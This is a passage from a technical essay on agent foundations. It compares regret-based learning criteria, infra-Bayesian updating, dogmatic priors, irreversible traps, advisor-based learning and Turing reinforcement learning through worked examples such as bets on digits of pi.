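Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the general theory of such hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory separates uncertainty to which an agent can reasonably assign probabilities from uncertainty to which it cannot. The agent averages over the first kind and prepares for the worst case of the second.

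Ordinary conditioning can make an agent that judges plans by their worst case abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportion. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise the agent must bet on red or black, and wins $1 if it is right. If it plans to bet on black, it wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion. If it plans to bet on red, its probability of winning could be as low as 1/3, when there are no yellow balls. So the agent plans to bet on black.

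Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions every distribution in its set on this, the worst-case probability of black is 0, because there may be no black balls, and that of red is 1/3. The agent then switches to red, even though its plan already covered this case.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents the switch. For each distribution, it adds the expected winnings from the outcome the news ruled out, here the chance of a yellow ball times $1. Betting on black then has a value of 2/3 under every distribution, while betting on red may have a value of only 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

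Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. In their experiments, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learners, and they report that it also chose optimally in Newcomb's problem.

### Fast learners and hard problems

Partial hypotheses suit bounded agents because a full description of the world is too complex for them. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of models containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents. If Alice's best way of learning about Bob is more complex than any strategy she considers possible for him, and the same is true of Bob with respect to Alice, then at least one of them has not considered the strategy the other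 actually uses.

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for environments that react to everything the agent has done. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. An option can also be a whole plan for an episode of several steps, so the agent can look further ahead than a BRIA does. Comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight would not work here, because in some such problems the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the length of the episode. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

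*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast learner for a special case. Options are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps a set of candidate average outcomes. It picks the option with the best worst case over that set and repeats it until the observed average falls too far outside the set. Then it enlarges the set, which it needs to do only about log T times. Its regret grows roughly as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

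Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart instead of a ball, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for the travelling salesman problem and many others that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In that case, finding the best option is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Low regret can therefore be impossible for a bounded agent even if some slower learner could achieve it.

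Kosoy and Pathak also explain why it is not enough for average regret to go to zero. Suppose a learner needs 2^n steps to process n observations. A fast program can imitate it by processing only the first 20 observations by round one million, and the 21st by round two million. Its average regret still goes to zero, but extremely slowly. They rule out such delays by requiring total regret over T rounds to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, such as T^0.9. The BRIA criterion has no such requirement, so it permits equally long delays.

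### How the standards compare

| | Regret against the best expert | Regret against the worst-case value | BRIA criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of untaken options | Definite | Within limits given by a true hypothesis | Undefined |
| Random choice | Necessary if the environment can predict a deterministic agent | Unnecessary in the simplified adversarial offer, useful in some other problems | Never required |
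| Regret after T rounds | At most √(2TK ln N) with Exp4 | Roughly √T for some classes of hypotheses | No limit |
| Must a hypothesis be true? | No | Yes, at least in part of what it could have described | No |

Requiring a true hypothesis weakens the low-regret standard in the pi bet. Suppose the sure payment is 0.2 in every round. Each digit is fixed, so the hypothesis that it has an even chance of being 1 is not literally true. A hypothesis that covers every round can be true only if it allows the digit to pay either 0 or 1, so its worst case is 0. Low regret against the worst-case value then requires the agent to earn only 0.2 a round, whereas a BRIA must earn 0.5.

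The learner's limits can close this gap. Suppose no test that runs as fast as the learner can distinguish the digits from coin tosses. Then a learner that would earn nearly 0.5 a round from coin tosses must earn nearly as much from the digits, because otherwise its earnings would distinguish the two. This argument fails for a learner that runs long enough to compute the digits, so it depends on results such as Kosoy and Pathak's, which show that a fast learner exists.

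## What does a long-run standard say about the decision at hand?

The BRIA criterion, like logical induction and Hannan consistency, is a condition on an infinite sequence, so no finite number of choices can violate it. This is the most serious objection to judging agents by how they update, because every decision anyone actually faces falls within a finite initial part of the sequence.

### A million absurd rounds

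Suppose two agents face the repeated pi bet, where the sure payment is 0.6 in every round. The careful agent is a BRIA that takes the sure payment except in rare tests. The reckless agent spends the first million rounds betting on the digit and estimating a reward of 1 each time. After that, it copies the careful agent, and the later problems and rewards are the same for both.

The reckless agent is also a BRIA, because a finite number of rounds cannot change what happens in the limit. Its early overestimation totals about 500,000, which adds only 0.0005 to its average over a billion rounds.

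The argument also holds for more rounds than any machine will ever play, so no finite record of choices, however bad, can show that an agent fails the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a rational agent need not bet at even odds "out-of-the-box", but choosing badly for an entire lifetime is much harder to excuse than making a bad first bet.

Not all statements about limits are this empty in practice. A fair coin could land heads a million times in a row, but this is so improbable that anyone who saw it would stop believing the coin was fair. The BRIA criterion assigns no probabilities to how an agent begins, so even a million absurd rounds at the start are not evidence that the agent fails the criterion.

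### Adding a rate of learning

A regret bound with a definite rate does exclude the reckless agent. Over a million rounds, that agent loses about 0.1 a round compared with the sure payment, or 100,000 in total, whereas Exp4's bound for a thousand rules is about 5,257. But an agent could still make some 52,000 such bets within that bound, and it could make them all at the start.

A long-run rate cannot guarantee a good first choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If it takes the left option with probability p, its expected loss is 1 − p when the left option is better and p when the right one is. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no guarantee that covers both cases can keep the expected first-round loss below 1/2.

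The BRIA auction does better than the criterion requires, because its allowances can limit the agent's total overestimation in the first million rounds to about 24. If the hypothesis that recommends the sure 0.6 is first on the list, it can bid its full promise from round 2 on. The agent's estimates are then at least 0.6, so it must earn at least about 599,975 over those million rounds. But even in tenth place, that hypothesis might not collect enough wealth to make that bid within any realistic number of rounds. A designer who wants good early choices has to put the right hypotheses near the top, which takes some knowledge of the problems the agent will face.

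Kosoy prefers to take the limit as the agent's planning horizon grows, counting losses over the whole horizon. If an agent cares mostly about the next thousand years, she argues, it hardly matters how well it does a million years from now. A million wasted rounds are then a complete failure for a horizon of a million rounds, but a loss of at most 0.1 percent for a horizon of a billion. Early mistakes therefore count, but we can infer little about a particular short horizon from a result about ever longer ones unless the bound comes with definite numbers.

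### Adding a prior

A prior gives every possible environment a probability before the agent has seen anything, so it can be used to evaluate even the first choice. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a well-known example. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and maximises expected future reward. No computer could run it, but a bounded agent might imitate it on a smaller scale.

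How short a program is depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that this matters little for predicting a computable sequence, because changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. (The constant may still be larger than the number of predictions an agent will ever make.) They show that when an agent has to choose actions, a bad choice of language can do permanent damage.

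One example is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward for ever once the agent breaks it. With suitable weights, the agent's credence in this world stays at about 91 percent as long as it obeys. The agent then expects at most 0.09 from breaking the rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it obeys whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never learns that doing so would go unpunished.

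Leike and Hutter also prove that if an agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, then for any policy there is a prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight and makes that policy the only optimal one. Even if nobody would choose such a dogmatic prior, we need a standard for initial credences to exclude it. The lack of such a standard was the original difficulty in the pi bet.

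*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions the remedy of making AIXI explore more. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such exploration can correct a bad prior if the agent survives it.

### Which series does a decision belong to?

In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, with a 1 at every even position, including position 10^100. Suppose an agent has learned from many bets on pi that remote binary digits are worth 1/2. It is now offered either a sure 0.6 or a payoff equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of 1/3, and it takes the 0.6. The agent has applied its lesson correctly if this decision is classed with bets on remote digits, but it has blundered if the decision is classed with questions about fractions and it has often worked with repeating digits.

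The BRIA criterion doesn't require anyone to sort decisions into series, because all the agent's decisions form one sequence and each hypothesis can specialise in some of them. But the same problem arises in choosing between hypotheses, because if no fraction has come up before, a hypothesis that makes an exception for 1/3 has the same record as one that doesn't. In the auction, the agent bets on the digit of 1/3 only if a hypothesis that recommends the bet has collected enough wealth to outbid 0.6, and that may depend on the hypothesis's place on the list.

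In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski calls the need to place decisions in an infinite sequence "a big limitation", because different sequences can favour different strategies for the same decision, as in the bet on a logical coin.

Demski compares the choice of sequence to the choice of a prior. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, using the broader of two sequences unless there is information to the contrary. He doesn't expect anyone to find a good universal sequence. For the bet on 1/3, a broader sequence helps only if it includes fractions and one of the strategies treats them separately.

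By 2019, Demski thought giving the agent the sequence was a form of cheating, because whoever chooses the sequence has already interpreted the situation for the agent. Theorists could still use a sequence to analyse the agent's performance, but the agent would have to work out for itself which other problems were relevant.

### Choices that cannot be undone

So far, an early mistake has not changed the later problems. Suppose instead that every round offers a choice between a sure 0.6 and a red button, and that pressing the button reduces the reward to 0 in that round and every later one. An agent that never presses it earns 0.6 a round forever, but it is not a BRIA. A simple hypothesis recommends pressing the button and promises a reward of 1, and the agent keeps rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

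To meet the criterion, the agent has to press the red button. Afterwards it can satisfy the criterion forever with estimates close to 0, since it can't earn more by following any hypothesis. In the auction worked through earlier, the overpromising hypothesis won the first round. If it had recommended the red button instead of the digit, that choice would have ruined the agent immediately.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result for agents that plan ahead. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, because no other policy would do better from there.

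Such an agent must keep trying every computable course of action that it keeps getting the opportunity to try. If it gave one up for good, it would fail in an environment that has looked just like the real one so far but, after one more try, would pay the maximum reward for ever. If each dangerous attempt carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 10,000 independent attempts is about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it no longer has any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards for ever.

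One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he did not jump.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. A BRIA can be computable because it has to cover only a limited class of hypotheses. It may still press the red button, because even a very small class can include the advice to press it.

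Learning faster would not solve the problem either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with the same two actions. In one, the first action gives a reward of 1 every time, and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot be sure of avoiding that state, and every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two.

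### Assuming safety, weighing risks and asking for advice

Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming there are no traps. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy says something like this assumption is enough to make learning possible. The assumption is harmless for small bets on digits of pi, but she considers it unacceptable for operating a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless the agent can train in a sufficiently realistic simulation.

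Another common approach divides time into episodes and compares how the agent does in each one with the best it could still have done after its earlier mistakes. Kosoy points out that an agent can enter a trap and still have low regret by this measure, because the measure compares later episodes only with the best the agent could do once trapped.

Demski suggests exploring only when the expected value of the information justifies the risk. He would like a proof that such an agent tries everything except what it considers too dangerous. An example from Cohen and colleagues shows how this kind of exploration can stop. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. It discounts future rewards by a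 factor of 0.9 per step.

On a scale where always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5, trying the second action at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59,

so exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the action will ever pay drops to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would have started to pay at the next step. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up in this way can be reasonable, given the dangers of endless exploration.

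This approach depends on the agent's credences about options it has never tried. An agent that underestimates the danger may still press the red button, while one with a dogmatic prior will treat every departure from its rule as fatal.

The agent could also ask for advice. In Kosoy's scheme, it can let an advisor choose the action in any round and observe the result. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

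Kosoy proves a regret bound for this scheme when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows about a thousandfold, while the number of requests for advice grows about tenfold. The advisor must never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring. The mentor need not be an expert, but people have to trust it not to cause the disaster they are worried about. A mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

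Advice is the most convincing of these replies where a mistake could be fatal. But like bounded optimality, it relies on someone other than the agent knowing enough about the situation.

### Practice before the first real try

Demski argued in 2019 that an agent can learn a great deal by reasoning before it observes a situation, just as it can by watching before it acts. It might invent mathematical puzzles to improve its reasoning, or play through imagined situations. Once an agent understands the rules of chess, its progress should depend more on how long it thinks than on how many real games it plays. An agent that practises in this way has already made many attempts by the time it faces its first real decision.

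The same is true of the pi bet. An agent that has never been offered such a bet can compute the first thousand binary digits of pi in a fraction of a second and count the 1s. It then has some experience of pi's digits before its first real bet, which makes a credence of 0.7 in a remote digit harder to excuse.

Kosoy objected to Demski's remark that "learning-theoretic agents" do not get things right on the first try. In her view, there are no "learning-theoretic agents", only agents with good learning-theoretic properties. A proof in learning theory that no agent can have a certain property also applies to agents that reason logically. She also asked how an agent could discover the rules of chess without a training history. She warned that philosophical questions that leave out this history may be poor starting points or may not make sense.

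Demski replied that he did not want to do without training. The agent's history might teach it the rules of a game, perhaps without it ever playing, but not how to play well. Kosoy agreed that the obstacle is sometimes computation rather than a lack of observations.

Kosoy's point about impossibility is decisive for her two environments. Both are consistent with everything the agent knows, so no amount of thinking will reveal which action leads to the trap. The point does not apply to Demski's chess player, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are good and the player lacks only the computation to find them.

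Practice can mislead, however, if the easy cases differ from the real one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. An agent that practised on those 40 cases might bet heavily on another prime for n = 40 and lose, because the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Demski acknowledged that an agent can learn from imagined situations only if it can tell which are relevantly similar to its own, so practice does not remove the problem of choosing a series.

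### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy agreed that an agent could learn about hard computations by practising on easier ones, but did not think this required formal logic. She proposed connecting the agent to a computer, an idea she called Turing reinforcement learning and described as half-baked. The agent can have the computer run any program for a limited time, and it knows from the start that these computations give consistent answers. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world as behaving like the output of a program.

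Suppose a machine displays a number and pays the agent for saying correctly whether it is prime. A short program can test this by trying every divisor. The agent needs relatively few real rounds to learn that the payments match this program, but the program is too slow for large numbers. A much longer program gives the same answers quickly. The agent would need far more rounds to learn from real rounds alone that the payments match the longer program, because that hypothesis is so complex.

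In its spare time, the agent can run both programs on smaller numbers and learn that they agree, then use the fast program when the first large number appears. Kosoy suggested a guarantee that the agent would learn to exploit a combination of a mathematical and a physical hypothesis once it had enough computed examples for the mathematical one and, counted separately, enough real observations for the physical one. She had not worked out the details.

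In the later comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy suggests that this proposal could also cover the belief changes that interest radical probabilists. Demski objects that the agent would still follow the infra-Bayesian update rule, which rationality may not always require. Kosoy replies that someone who looks only at the agent's beliefs about the physical world would see them change without new physical evidence, because the evidence came from the agent's own computations. Demski agrees that radical probabilism can be understood this way, but prefers a more general account that leaves open where the hidden evidence comes from.

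### A slow predictor

Demski and Kosoy also discussed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. If the predictor learns from past choices and the agent cares enough about the future, Kosoy expects the agent to learn to take one box. Demski asked about an agent that cares so little about later rounds that the first is in effect the only one. This agent takes both boxes, although it would get more in that round if the predictor could foresee that it would take only one.

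Kosoy replied that taking both boxes is correct for an agent with those preferences. She also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and an agent that starts out ignorant has to care about the future far enough ahead to learn anything.

Demski answered that thinking takes time, so the agent could commit early to taking one box, while the slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. The agent might learn to do this by spending part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same kind.

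Kosoy then showed how a Turing reinforcement learner could reach the same result over repeated rounds. Suppose the predictor can simulate the agent as long as the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, the box will be full. In this problem, the agent benefits from limiting its own computation. But Kosoy's version still relies on repeated rounds, and Demski's relies on the smaller problems being good guides to the real one.

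### Which first failures can we excuse?

Suppose an agent turns down a sure 0.6 to bet on a remote digit of pi. If it knows nothing about such digits and has to answer immediately, we have no grounds to criticize it. If it had a free hour and knew the bet was coming, it could have computed some early digits, so its ignorance is a weaker excuse. If it still has credence 0.7 in a 1 after seeing 1,000 digits, it has failed to learn from them, though doing so would have taken little effort.

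The same bet need not be a mistake if the agent makes it only as an occasional test, so we have to know how the agent came to make it.

All these agents could still be BRIAs, so to reach our verdicts, besides applying the criterion, we have to judge that 1,000 digits are enough to learn from and that the next digit belongs in the same series. These judgements are easy for pi but harder when an agent is offered a bet on 1/3 after a long series of bets on pi.

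If an agent presses the red button without having had any warning, no method of learning could have guaranteed that it would avoid the mistake. The agent is much harder to excuse if it could have consulted a reliable advisor, or if it had seen similar buttons ruin other machines. It cannot learn from its own ruin, so it has to learn beforehand from what happened to other machines, and how much it is to blame depends on how similar those cases were to its own.
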